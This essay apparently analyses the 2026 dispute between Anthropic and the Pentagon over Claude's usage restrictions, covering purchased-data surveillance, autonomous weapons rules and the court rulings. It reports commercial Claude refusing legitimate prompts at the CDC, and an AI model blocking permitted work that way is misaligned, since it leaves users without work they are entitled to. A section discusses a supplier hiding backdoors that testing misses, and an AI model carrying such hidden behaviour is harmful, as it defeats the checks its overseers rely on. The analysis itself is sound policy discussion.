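- **US Special Operations Command** bought access to Locate X, a product that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it, and follow any one of them to see where else it has been.
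- **Unnamed military customers** bought data from X-Mode, a company that paid app developers to include its code in their products. Its sources included a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps.
- **Five Pentagon components**, including the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, bought "netflow" records, which can reveal the websites a person visits.

One of those five was the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which had vetted Anthropic for its security clearance. A senior Pentagon official confirmed in December 2023 that defence intelligence agencies were buying the locations of phones in the United States, so Michael's remark that the Pentagon is not the FBI is fair but incomplete.

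Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, said this material is so sensitive that if spies had collected it by traditional methods, "you wouldn't put it in a database, you'd keep it in a safe".

The agencies had legal reasons for thinking they needed no warrant. The Defense Intelligence Agency called *Carpenter* a narrow decision that did not address purchases or national security techniques. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, described further theories in 2022. One was that intelligence collection is a "special need" to which *Carpenter* may not apply. Another was that the seller can consent to the sale unless the person whose data is being sold is present and objects.

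These arguments predate *Chatrie*, which makes some of them harder to defend. *Carpenter* looks less narrow now that the Court has extended it from a week of location data to two hours, and from a carrier's records to an app's. The consent argument is also weaker, because the majority treated location data held by Google as the user's own. Google would then be like a landlord, who usually can't consent to a search of a tenant's flat. But the government can still invoke the distinctions between buying data and compelling its disclosure, and between intelligence and police work.

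According to Laperruque and Ringrose, Immigration and Customs Enforcement has claimed that buying location data raises no constitutional issue if the data identifies each phone by an advertising ID instead of a phone number. They called this claim spurious because a buyer can work out who owns the phone.

### Statutes about wiretaps and service providers

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires agencies to get a warrant, court order or subpoena before they demand certain records from companies that provide communications or remote computing services. Data brokers provide neither, so the Act restricts how an agency gets data from a phone company but not how it buys similar data from a broker, as the ACLU and CDT point out.

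The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) regulates several kinds of surveillance and physical search for intelligence purposes. For example, an agency that wants to wiretap an American in the United States for intelligence purposes generally needs an order for that person from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The Act does not explicitly mention purchases from data brokers, and the Pentagon maintains that it does not cover them.

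Most of the recent argument in Congress over FISA has been about Section 702, which lets agencies collect emails, calls and messages from American companies when the target is a foreigner abroad. A court approves the programme once a year rather than issuing a separate order for each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the privacy site anoni.net, cites an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

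Section 702 does not allow the government to target Americans, but when Americans write to a foreign target, the government collects those messages too. The FBI and other agencies can then search the collection for them without a warrant. The collection starts with selected foreigners, so it is not quite domestic mass surveillance, but an analyst can use it to learn about Americans whose cases no court has reviewed.

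Anthropic's exception might not have stopped the use of Claude on information collected under FISA, which may include Section 702 material. The ACLU and CDT cite New York Times reporting that the company had not objected to that use. They said this raised important questions about where Anthropic had drawn its line. The reporting also suggests that the disagreement with the Pentagon was mainly about data from other sources, such as purchases.

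Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026, but collection under it can continue until 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* explains that existing orders remain in force until they run out, and the court had approved a year of collection in March. Companies must therefore keep handing over data, as McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. If Congress has not renewed the law by the time those orders run out, agencies would have to rely on the older part of FISA.

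Some leading Democrats, including Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, want to renew the government's domestic surveillance powers before the new Congress takes office in January (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Democratic Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms, and other privacy advocates want a warrant requirement for searches about Americans. One option is to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, where the Senate committee also put its AI rules. Negotiators had not settled this by 18 November.

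The proposed warrant requirement would cover searches of the Section 702 collection but not purchased data. That is presumably why more than 25 civil society groups, in a letter of 12 November, asked Congress both to require the warrant and to end data purchases that avoid the courts.

### Executive Order 12333 and the Pentagon's manual

Much American intelligence collection abroad happens under Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, rather than under FISA. No court approves these programmes in advance. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs many of them, and the press has reported on some very large ones since 2013. According to the ACLU and CDT, the NSA collected nearly five billion phone location records and nearly 200 million text messages a day, and intercepted Google and Yahoo users' data as it moved between data centres overseas.

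The agency directs this collection at people abroad, but Americans' messages often travel through foreign cables or sit on foreign servers, so it can collect emails between two people in Chicago. The order leaves open much of what an agency may do with Americans' data collected this way.

DoD Manual 5240.01, issued in 2016, governs the Pentagon's intelligence activities. According to the two groups, it allows the department to intentionally collect publicly available information about Americans when officials reasonably believe the collection is necessary for one of its functions. The department counts information as publicly available if the public can get it "by subscription or purchase", so even an expensive location database that almost no private citizen has seen can qualify.

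The word "intentional" may weaken the rule further. ACLU and CDT suspect that when an agency buys a worldwide dataset to look for foreigners, it may not count the Americans in it as intentionally collected. They do not show that the Pentagon has treated any particular purchase this way, but the Defense Intelligence Agency knew that its data included Americans, because it sorted their data into a separate database.

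In 2024, ODNI added a framework for commercial data that applies across the intelligence agencies. Under it, agencies must limit their collection of sensitive personal information "to the maximum extent feasible", but only as far as their mission or administrative needs allow. An agency whose mission seems to require a lot of data can therefore collect it.

### Profiling a city from purchased data

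Suppose a Pentagon intelligence analyst is helping to protect a base near an American city with 500,000 phones. The analyst buys a month of location records for the whole city. Each record has an advertising ID, a time and a position, but no name. The analyst also buys web-browsing records and a broker's consumer profiles, then asks an AI model to match the phones to people and describe each resident's work, religion, politics and friends.

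| Rule | Does it stop the analyst? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Not clearly | Demanding the records from Google would be a search, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on buying them from a broker. |
| Stored Communications Act | No | It restricts demands to service providers, and the seller is a broker. |
| FISA, including Section 702 | Probably not | The analyst is not tapping anyone's communications, and the Pentagon reads the Act as not covering purchases. |
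| Executive Order 12333 and the Pentagon's manual | Only without a work-related reason | The manual treats purchasable data as public and requires a reasonable belief that it is necessary. |
| ODNI's 2024 framework | Probably not | It asks agencies to limit sensitive data, subject to the needs of their mission. |

The manual is probably the most serious obstacle. If the analyst wanted to know which neighbours supported the other political party, the project would break the rules, because no honest official could call the data necessary. But protecting a base is a real function of the department, and the analyst could argue that finding foreign agents who might live nearby requires knowing what is normal for everyone else. Officials might still reject the plan as excessive, but the department, not a judge, would make that decision.

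If the analyst worked for the Defense Intelligence Agency, the agency's policy would also require approval to search the American location data, but only from within the agency.

A small team could already do parts of this without a language model. Anyone with the location records can see where a phone is kept at night, look up the address and often find the owner's name. A federal appeals court noted in 2021 that a few points of location history are nearly always enough to identify someone. Ordinary software can repeat those steps for a whole city. Locate X users could already pick out every tracked phone at a clinic or a rally.

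The model would add most in interpreting the records. EFF gives the example of an agency that infers someone's connection to a mosque because the person visited the mosque's website, followed its social media accounts and was nearby during services. Each fact comes from a different kind of record, and someone has to connect them. A human analyst can do this for one resident, but if each profile took an hour, profiling 500,000 people would take 250 analysts about a year, and no base commander would get that many. A model could do much of the reading for a tiny fraction of the cost.

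When analysts are scarce, an agency has to choose whom to look at, and it usually needs a reason for choosing them. With an AI model, it could profile everyone first and look for suspects afterwards. This would be mass surveillance in the sense of Anthropic's exception, even though the analyst might not have broken any statute.

It could also make serious mistakes. Police in the United States are known to have wrongly arrested at least 12 people after relying on mistaken face recognition matches, according to the ACLU and CDT. If the model attached the wrong name or beliefs to 1% of the phones, the base would have 5,000 false profiles. Most of those residents would never find out, so they couldn't correct their profiles.

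Most of the rules in the table govern how the government gets information. None of them clearly treats a model joining the records as a new search that needs its own court approval. The Supreme Court came closer to this problem in June than it had before. It said that limiting officials to two hours of data gave people little protection when officials could choose those hours from a database of everyone's movements. A later court could extend that reasoning to a model that goes through the whole database, but no court has done so yet.

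### Internal rules and oversight

Michael responded for the Pentagon in March that it already has plenty of controls of its own. For purchased data, his argument would be that an analyst needs a proper purpose and a supervisor's approval, and that separate storage and written procedures make casual misuse less likely. Congress's intelligence committees can also ask questions.

The figures for Section 702 offer some support for this. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that the FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, by the bureau's own count. No judge had to approve each search, so a large agency can apparently cut back without a warrant requirement. But the FBI cut back while Congress was debating the searches, and in 2024 Congress wrote the bureau's approval procedures into law. The government also publishes the number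 of searches. No comparable law covers purchased data, and ACLU and CDT note that agencies need not publicly list their national security uses of AI.

How strict internal rules are also depends on the officials who interpret them. FISA once allowed the government to demand business records that were "relevant" to a foreign intelligence investigation. The government secretly decided that this covered the records of virtually every phone call to, from or within the United States, and the NSA collected them for nearly a decade. The theory was that a small fraction might later be useful. An agency could make almost the same argument for buying a city's location data and using a model to search it for patterns.

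That programme had formal oversight, but the public learned of it in 2013 from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published a useful report on the programme in January 2014, after the leak. Government lawyers had also secretly approved warrantless wiretapping after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and outsiders could not examine their reasoning for years.

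These examples are old and don't prove that today's Pentagon is profiling cities, but they show that officials can call a very large programme lawful, whether sincerely or for convenience, when nobody outside can check. The Pentagon can also loosen its own rules, although Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board might not be able to waive a manual that carries out a presidential order.

The courts have not been a reliable check either. To sue, people must normally show that the surveillance affected them, which is very difficult if the programme is secret. When plaintiffs do find public evidence, the government can argue that the case would expose state secrets. The ACLU and CDT add that investigators have sometimes rebuilt a trail of evidence from other sources to hide how they first found a suspect, so defendants never learn about the surveillance they could have challenged.

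Laperruque and Ringrose also warn that secrecy would make it hard even to start a case about purchased data. The Virginia police got their warrant for Google's records in June 2019, and the Supreme Court took until June 2026 to rule that the police had conducted a search. At that pace, a resident of the analyst's city who discovered the profile today and sued would get an answer near the end of 2033.

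## What the rules and the evidence say about autonomous weapons

No federal statute forbids the US military to use a weapon that picks and attacks its own targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says that US policy doesn't forbid it either, contrary to a number of news reports. No treaty bans such weapons outright. Army Recognition reported that roughly 30 countries have called for a ban, but the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) says that governments negotiating in Geneva were still sharply divided when their session ended in March. They were preparing for a review conference in November, and any treaty from such talks would bind the United States only if it joined.

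The any-lawful-use clause would therefore have left most decisions about these weapons to the Pentagon's own policy and the general law of armed conflict. Neither bans what Anthropic wanted to exclude, so its exception would have added a real restriction.

### Directive 3000.09

The policy is called Directive 3000.09. Ash Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version in 2012, as Breaking Defense reported. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by what they can do once someone has switched them on:

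- **Autonomous weapons** can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- **Operator-supervised autonomous weapons** can do the same, but an operator can step in and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.
- **Semi-autonomous weapons** attack only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. They may find, track and rank possible targets themselves, and home in on the chosen one after launch.

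The Pentagon's category of autonomous weapons includes supervised ones, so it is wider than Anthropic's exception, which probably did not cover a weapon with an operator watching it.

The upper limit of the semi-autonomous category is harder to define. A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered to take cover, the directive does not make clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. Software would then be deciding which tanks had belonged to the formation the operator chose.

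The same drone can also fall into different categories depending on how an army uses it. Anduril's Altius can reportedly carry out a whole mission on its own, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. An army could presumably drop that step without buying a new drone. If Claude had been part of such a system, Anthropic would have had no direct way to notice the change.

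### Human judgment and senior review

Every weapon the directive covers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explained in April that a person can assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon, which can then operate by itself, so nobody has to approve each attack. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the standard was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

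This is easier to defend for some weapons than for others. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radars on its own since the early 1990s. A commander who knows that the only radars in an area belong to the enemy has made most of the important judgments before launching one, while a commander who sends a drone into a town to look for armed men has made far fewer of them. Both launches could satisfy the directive if senior officials found the level of judgment appropriate. Both would fall under Anthropic's exception if nobody supervised the drones.

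Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. One of the three who approve development is the under secretary for research and engineering, which is Michael's job. Among other things, the officials have to verify that:

- the weapon will break off an attack, or ask an operator for more input, if it cannot stay within the intended time and area;
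- its design takes account of the risks to people and things that are not targets;
- the department has plans to test it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to defeat it;
- lawyers have done a preliminary review.

The Pentagon could fairly argue that this process made the exception unnecessary. If Claude is as unreliable as Amodei said, a weapon that depended on it ought to fail the review. The argument is weaker because the directive sets no numerical standard. It requires the department to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the officials decide what is acceptable. In cases of "urgent military need", any of four senior officials, including Michael, can also ask the deputy secretary to waive the review.

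The main exemptions from senior review are for semi-autonomous weapons and for supervised weapons that shoot at objects rather than people to defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or drones. These still go through ordinary testing and legal review. The directive does not apply to cyber tools or unarmed vehicles. It also does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out.

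### Changes and waivers

Hegseth can change the directive without a vote in Congress, and Trump has told him to. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave him until 3 September to issue an update and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update, so the 2023 version is still the best public guide to its policy.

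The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary to tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and explain why. The next year's act required annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that the act for fiscal 2026 extended the reporting requirements to waivers. The Pentagon must now send the committees an unclassified notice within 30 days, giving its reasons, the weapon concerned and how long the waiver should last.

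These are all reporting requirements, and none lets the committees block a decision. No waiver from 2025 or 2026 seems to be publicly known, but there could have been one, since the notices go to the committees rather than the public.

The reviewers will probably have more work soon. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants a new headquarters for its scattered drone efforts to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Many drones need an operator to choose their targets, so the plan does not show that the Pentagon has relaxed its rules.

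In October the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, reported that Pentagon weapons and other projects with AI did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it surveyed included target recognition. This weakens the case for relying on the department's autonomous weapons directive alone, because the directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's ethical principles for AI.

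### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict applies to every attack, whether a soldier or a computer picks the target. Attackers must distinguish soldiers and military objects from civilians and civilian property, and may not aim at civilians. They may not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, such as checking the target again or waiting until a street is empty. A weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military target is unlawful in itself.

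The any-lawful-use clause already ruled out some unreliable weapons. If Claude could not tell a soldier from a farmer, letting it choose whom to shoot in a village would be illegal, so either draft would forbid it. The exception made a difference when Claude was reliable enough for a military lawyer to approve its use but still made more mistakes than Anthropic would accept. It also gave American troops some protection from their own side's weapons, a danger that worried Amodei and that the law of armed conflict largely does not address.

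Weighing civilian harm against military advantage is probably the hardest of these duties to hand to software, because the two have no common unit. A commander can often do the weighing in advance. For example, before sending a drone to destroy a particular bridge at three in the morning, the commander can estimate how many cars will be on it. But if the drone spends six hours choosing its own targets across a district, the commander has to make that estimate for places and times not yet known, or leave it to the software.

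### What Claude would do in a weapon

The software in existing weapons mostly does narrow jobs. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that crashes into its target, could keep pursuing a target selected by an operator after losing their data link. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with drones that could correct their course and recognise targets after losing radio contact, although operators had chosen the final target groups. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator. Missile defences use specialised programs to track incoming objects and calculate how to hit them. None of these jobs obviously requires a general-purpose language model.

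Claude is also poorly suited to what may be the main military use of full autonomy. The Congressional Research Service expects autonomous weapons to be useful where an enemy has cut or jammed communications. According to Albergotti, classified users in February reached Claude through Amazon's top-secret cloud and Palantir's software. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach a model in a distant data centre. Engineers might put a smaller model on the drone, but the version the Pentagon was already using would be more useful at a headquarters.

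There, Claude could read intelligence reports, combine them with sensor data, suggest targets and assign drones to them. If an officer chose the targets, the drones would count as semi-autonomous, because the directive lets software point out and rank possible targets for a person.

The harder case is a headquarters that lets Claude choose the targets and sends the coordinates straight to the drones. Each drone would look like an ordinary weapon guided to set coordinates. But the directive defines an operator as a person, so no operator would have selected the targets, and the whole arrangement ought to count as autonomous. The Pentagon could reply that planning software is not a weapon, and the directive excludes systems that are not weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, argues for closing this gap by treating software that selects targets and decides when to strike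 as a weapon system itself.

Anthropic's exception seems to cover this arrangement more clearly than the directive does, because nobody at this headquarters would be involved in selecting or attacking the target.

### The evidence on reliability

There is very little public evidence about how well Claude would do any of this. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon was not publicly known as of April to be using Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, so there was no public combat record. Amodei gave no error rates in his February statement. He was also describing the models available then, and newer ones may do better.

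The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that models like Claude can give answers that diverge from their developers' goals or reflect mistaken judgments in their training data, and that the risk grows when they act with little or no supervision. These facts are a good reason for caution, but they do not show how often Claude would fail at a particular military task, or whether a tired soldier would fail more often.

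A single accuracy figure would not settle that. Suppose a drone flies over 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are enemy tanks and the rest are civilian, and its model classifies each vehicle correctly 99% of the time. It would find almost all the tanks, but would also mistake about 10 civilian vehicles for tanks. If it attacked every vehicle it classified as a tank, about a third of those it hit would be civilian. That share would be higher if tanks were rarer.

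Rare mistakes also take a lot of testing to rule out. To be 95% confident that a model errs less than once in 1,000 decisions, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without an error. The trials would have to resemble the war in which the weapon is used, where the enemy may use decoys, camouflage and jamming. Claude's answers also vary, so it could pass a trial once and fail the same trial later.

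Much of this work might have to start again with each new model. The directive requires a new senior review if changes to a weapon's algorithms take it outside what the officials approved. For a weapon that chooses whom to attack, that requirement would be hard to reconcile with Hegseth's goal of using new models within 30 days of their release.

Congress ordered a standard assessment method last year, but it is not due until June 2027, and the first assessments are not due until January 2028. Assessments are required only for systems with at least 500 users a year, as Basumallik and colleagues noted, so a targeting program that 50 specialists use could be exempt. If the program counted as part of a weapon, the directive's testing rules would still apply.

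### Offensive and defensive weapons

Michael wrote on 4 February that the Pentagon saw no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, but the directive's exemptions depend on something very close to that distinction. A supervised weapon can skip senior review if it fires at objects, not people, to protect a base or a crewed ship or vehicle from an urgent or overwhelming attack. The Pentagon has therefore found wording precise enough for its own officials to apply. However, the exemption only determines who must approve a weapon, while Anthropic's exception determined whether the Pentagon could use Claude at all.

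The counter-drone laser in Michael's example of a night attack would be exempt from senior review if an operator was on duty and could stop it, but not if everyone was asleep. A mistake could still be terrible, for instance if the laser hit a passenger plane, but the system would not be choosing people to attack.

If the same system traced the drones to their launch site and attacked the crew, a commander could reasonably call this defending the base, which supports Michael's point that the word "defensive" is too loose. But the attack would fall outside the exemption, because the crew are people and might be many miles from the base. The directive avoids much of the problem by specifying the target and the setting.

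The Pentagon also treats counter-drone weapons as a separate category for some purposes. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo meant to reform the lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding these weapons. Officials evidently expect to know which weapons the memo covers, though some cases may still be hard to classify.

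The Golden Dome missile shield fits the directive's exemption less easily. Its interceptors would also aim at objects, but a shield over a whole country is hard to describe as the defence of an installation, so it would probably need senior review. An operator might also have time to do little more than agree with the software. If Anthropic had copied the exemption into the contract, it might not have covered Golden Dome, the system Michael most wanted to discuss.

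Anthropic says its wording was broader. A spokesman told Albergotti that every version of its proposed contract language would have allowed Claude to support "missile defense and similar uses", and Amodei repeated at the meeting with Hegseth that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defence. Michael himself says Anthropic also agreed to an exception for the drone attack. The scope of "similar uses" is less clear. Shooting down artillery shells probably qualifies, but destroying an enemy launcher just before it fires could be argued either way.

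A Pentagon official objected to the whole approach, telling Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Commanders already work with exceptions in the Pentagon's own directive, but they can ask a military lawyer, rather than a supplier, what those exceptions mean.

### What testing could settle

Some of the disagreement about weapons was factual. Testers could measure how often Claude mistakes one kind of object for another, how much worse it performs when someone tries to deceive it, and whether it does better than trained crews or specialised software. They could also measure how many of its mistakes a supervising operator catches in the time available. Amodei had offered to work with the Pentagon on research and prototypes, and such trials could have given both sides grounds to narrow the exception task by task. For example, Claude might have qualified to shoot down drones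 over a base long before anyone trusted it to identify fighters in a town.

The two sides would have had to agree on a pass mark before the trials, since no experiment could determine what it should be. Hegseth was willing to accept more errors for speed. Amodei said Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that put troops and civilians at risk. Taken literally, that would rule out almost anything used in a war. Comparing Claude with the people or software it would replace seems a fairer standard, and Senator Slotkin's bill uses a similar one for its waiver. But the two sides could still disagree about how much better than a soldier a machine has to be.

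Good accuracy results would not address Amodei's fear that a handful of people could control an army of drones, because that fear is not about accuracy. If the results were bad, Michael could have accepted that Claude was unfit to control a weapon, kept it out of every weapon the Pentagon owned, and still refused to sign a contract in which a supplier made that decision for him.

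## Whether the restrictions were a veto and a security risk

### The Michael memo

The Pentagon could have rejected Anthropic's terms and bought another model. In his memo of 2 March, Michael went further and treated the terms as part of a danger to national security. He wrote that during the talks Anthropic had gone from "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to an unacceptable threat. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted his reasons:

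- Anthropic insisted on terms that limited the Pentagon more than the law does.
- It claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain".
- It used the talks for publicity and became more hostile in the press.
- Its leaders questioned the use of Claude during active military operations.

Michael, who distrusted Anthropic, also said it could disable Claude, or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation, if it thought the military had crossed a redline. He said Claude could "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data. In his view, the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors (secret ways into the system).

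To show a risk of sabotage, Michael needed evidence of both motive and means. Almost any software supplier could harm its customers in some way, but hardly any want to, and even a hostile supplier can do little to a system it cannot reach. Most of the memo concerns motive, but its most alarming claims are about means, and those are the easiest to check.

### Calling Anthropic for an exception

Michael based the claim about an approval role on a conversation at the negotiating meeting of 4 December. In a sworn declaration of 24 March, he wrote that Anthropic's leaders told him there that the Pentagon "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception to one of the redlines. He tells a version of this story in interviews, in which missiles are on their way and Anthropic suggests a phone call. Anthropic denies this account and says it had agreed to let the Pentagon use Claude for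 missile defence.

Judge Lin found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had tried to restrict operational decisions beyond its usage policy. She read the declaration as describing an offer to allow exceptions to that policy. That is a fair reading, since Michael was describing how the Pentagon could get permission for something the contract would otherwise forbid. But such an offer can still leave the supplier to decide, during an attack, whether to allow an exception.

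A "veto" usually means the power to block a particular decision that someone else has made. A use restriction that both sides settle in advance gives the supplier no such power, because the supplier has nothing left to decide after signing. But if the restriction allows exceptions on request, the supplier decides each request. If Anthropic really told Michael to call, it was proposing something close to a veto within the two restricted areas, probably in an attempt to be flexible. A written exception for missile defence, which Anthropic says it offered, would have avoided the problem.

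Even the arrangement Michael described would not have let Anthropic stop anyone from using Claude. If an officer with 90 seconds to act had skipped the call, Claude would still have worked. Anthropic would not have seen the request, and if it had found out later, it could only have complained of a breach or tried to end the contract.

The restriction would have had most of its effect much earlier, while engineers were planning the system. A contractor's lawyers are unlikely to let their company build a missile shield around software whose licence forbids that use. Michael could reasonably object to losing an option at that stage, but the restriction only limits what the Pentagon can build with one product, which is far less than Hegseth's "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

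### What Anthropic can do to an installed model

The facts about how Claude Gov works come mainly from declarations by Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector business. They had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the government did not contradict them with evidence of its own. According to the district court, a new version reaches the Pentagon in four steps:

1. Anthropic trains the model and provides it to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. Its role in the deployment is limited to that.
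2. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test the model's security and behaviour. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run the tests.
3. If the model passes, the Pentagon approves it for use. From then on the model is static. Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down.
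4. To change anything in the model, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which goes through the same tests before the Pentagon installs it.

Anthropic could not have switched off Claude Gov during a battle, and the installed model could not have drifted as new data arrived, because its training was over. Michael seems to have had in mind something like the software most people are used to, which a company can update overnight. The same facts about Claude Gov explain why the usage policy is only a contractual limit. Anthropic would probably learn of a breach only if someone told it.

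By the summer the government had stopped defending the claim about interference during an operation. Its lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. They argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build something harmful into a future version. In one filing they wrote that the company could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to suit its own moral and policy judgments.

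This argument is much better. Testers can check only a limited number of situations, so a model could in principle behave well in all of them and badly in a rare one that nobody tried. For example, it might give poor advice only when a prompt mentioned a particular country. The Pentagon's tests make this kind of tampering harder to hide, but they cannot rule it out.

But the argument applies to every company that trains models, including those that signed the any-lawful-use clause. To single out Anthropic, the government needed a reason to think it was more likely than the others to tamper, and Lin concluded that the government offered only a general lack of trust. Anthropic had also told the Pentagon which uses it objected to, while a supplier planning to sabotage those uses in secret would have done better to sign the clause and say nothing.

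### The health agency and the raid

In court, government lawyers cited two incidents as reasons for that lack of trust. In one, the commercial version of Claude had refused prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a problem Anthropic helped fix. Lin found nothing to suggest that the agency thought Anthropic had set the limits maliciously or even carelessly, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution.

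The refusals show that a supplier's choices can unintentionally stop a government user from doing legitimate work. That is a good reason to test a model on an agency's own tasks before relying on it, as the Pentagon already did with Claude Gov. But the refusals are very weak evidence of sabotage, because the limits applied to commercial customers in general and Anthropic worked to get around them once it knew about the problem.

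The other incident concerned a military operation abroad. Michael said in a declaration of 17 March that an unnamed Anthropic executive had commented to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. In the memo, he had attributed the questioning to "Anthropic leadership". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that he wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software.

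The operation appears to have been the Maduro raid, and the supplier appears to have been Palantir. Anthropic suggested in court that the Pentagon had misunderstood the conversation. But Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic itself put press articles into the D.C. Circuit's record that described the company as having raised concerns with Palantir. The administrative record in California does not show whether the executive was worried about the morality of the raid, its legality, or Claude's ability to do the job.

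A supplier that asks how its product performed in a dangerous setting may only want to know whether it worked. Even if the executive disapproved of the raid, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

Michael also wrote in the memo that this use of Claude was "clearly permitted under the Terms of Service" in the contractor's existing agreement. If so, the restrictions did not hinder the military in the one operation he cited against them. His complaint was about a question from a supplier's staff. Officers may have good reason to dislike such questions about a secret raid, but a contract that allowed every lawful use would not have prevented anyone from asking.

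### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled on Trump's order to all federal agencies, Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic, and his designation of the company under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a military procurement law. She granted summary judgment, finding no factual dispute that needed a trial. Anthropic won on free speech, due process and most of its claims under the laws that govern federal agencies.

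For its speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for the measures. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures without that speech. Its lawyers argued that the case was about a contract and involved no speech. Lin disagreed because Anthropic had been arguing in public about the proper limits on the government's use of AI, which is a matter of general concern even when it comes up in a negotiation.

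The strongest evidence of motive came from Michael, who complained in the memo that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat with DoW" and gave its hostility in the press as a reason the risk had grown. It is hard to see how a newspaper interview could make an installed model less secure. Anthropic had also made the same objections directly to the Pentagon, so its public statements revealed little that Michael did not already know, even if, as the government might argue, a supplier's public conduct can sometimes reveal its intentions.

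Lin also relied on the government's argument about future models. She reasoned that if Anthropic might tamper with them whatever its contract said, it could not have avoided punishment by signing. This inference goes a little too far, because the government's lawyers were describing the Pentagon's worries months after the event, and Hegseth's ultimatum in February had implied that signing would be enough. Still, the lawyers' argument is hard to reconcile with the ultimatum, since signing a contract would not prevent sabotage.

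No company has a right to a government contract, but the Constitution's guarantee of due process protects a company when officials damage its reputation while taking away its right to compete for federal work. Lin found that this had happened to Anthropic, which had no chance to respond before the announcements of 27 February and learned the factual basis for the designation only through the lawsuit. A hearing might have made a difference because Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to installed models.

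Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted ..." a national security system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She also held that the designation was arbitrary, meaning the government had not given adequate reasons for it.

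The government conceded that it had made procedural errors as well. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The officials who recommended the designation relied instead on an analysis from the department's chief information officer and attached the memo by Michael, who runs research and engineering.

The government won on a few points. Lin rejected the claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, and ruled in favour of agencies that had done nothing against Anthropic. On the claim about agencies ending their dealings with the company, she also ruled for those that had taken only interim steps. She did not order the Pentagon to keep Claude. Her March injunction had already allowed the department to move to other suppliers by lawful means, and she repeated in the August ruling that it may choose any supplier it likes.

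In a response the next day, the America First Policy Institute agreed with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review by invoking national security. But it thought she had given too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that a supplier's conditions create. Such uncertainty is a sensible reason to change suppliers, which her ruling permits, but not to ban private business with Anthropic.

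### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

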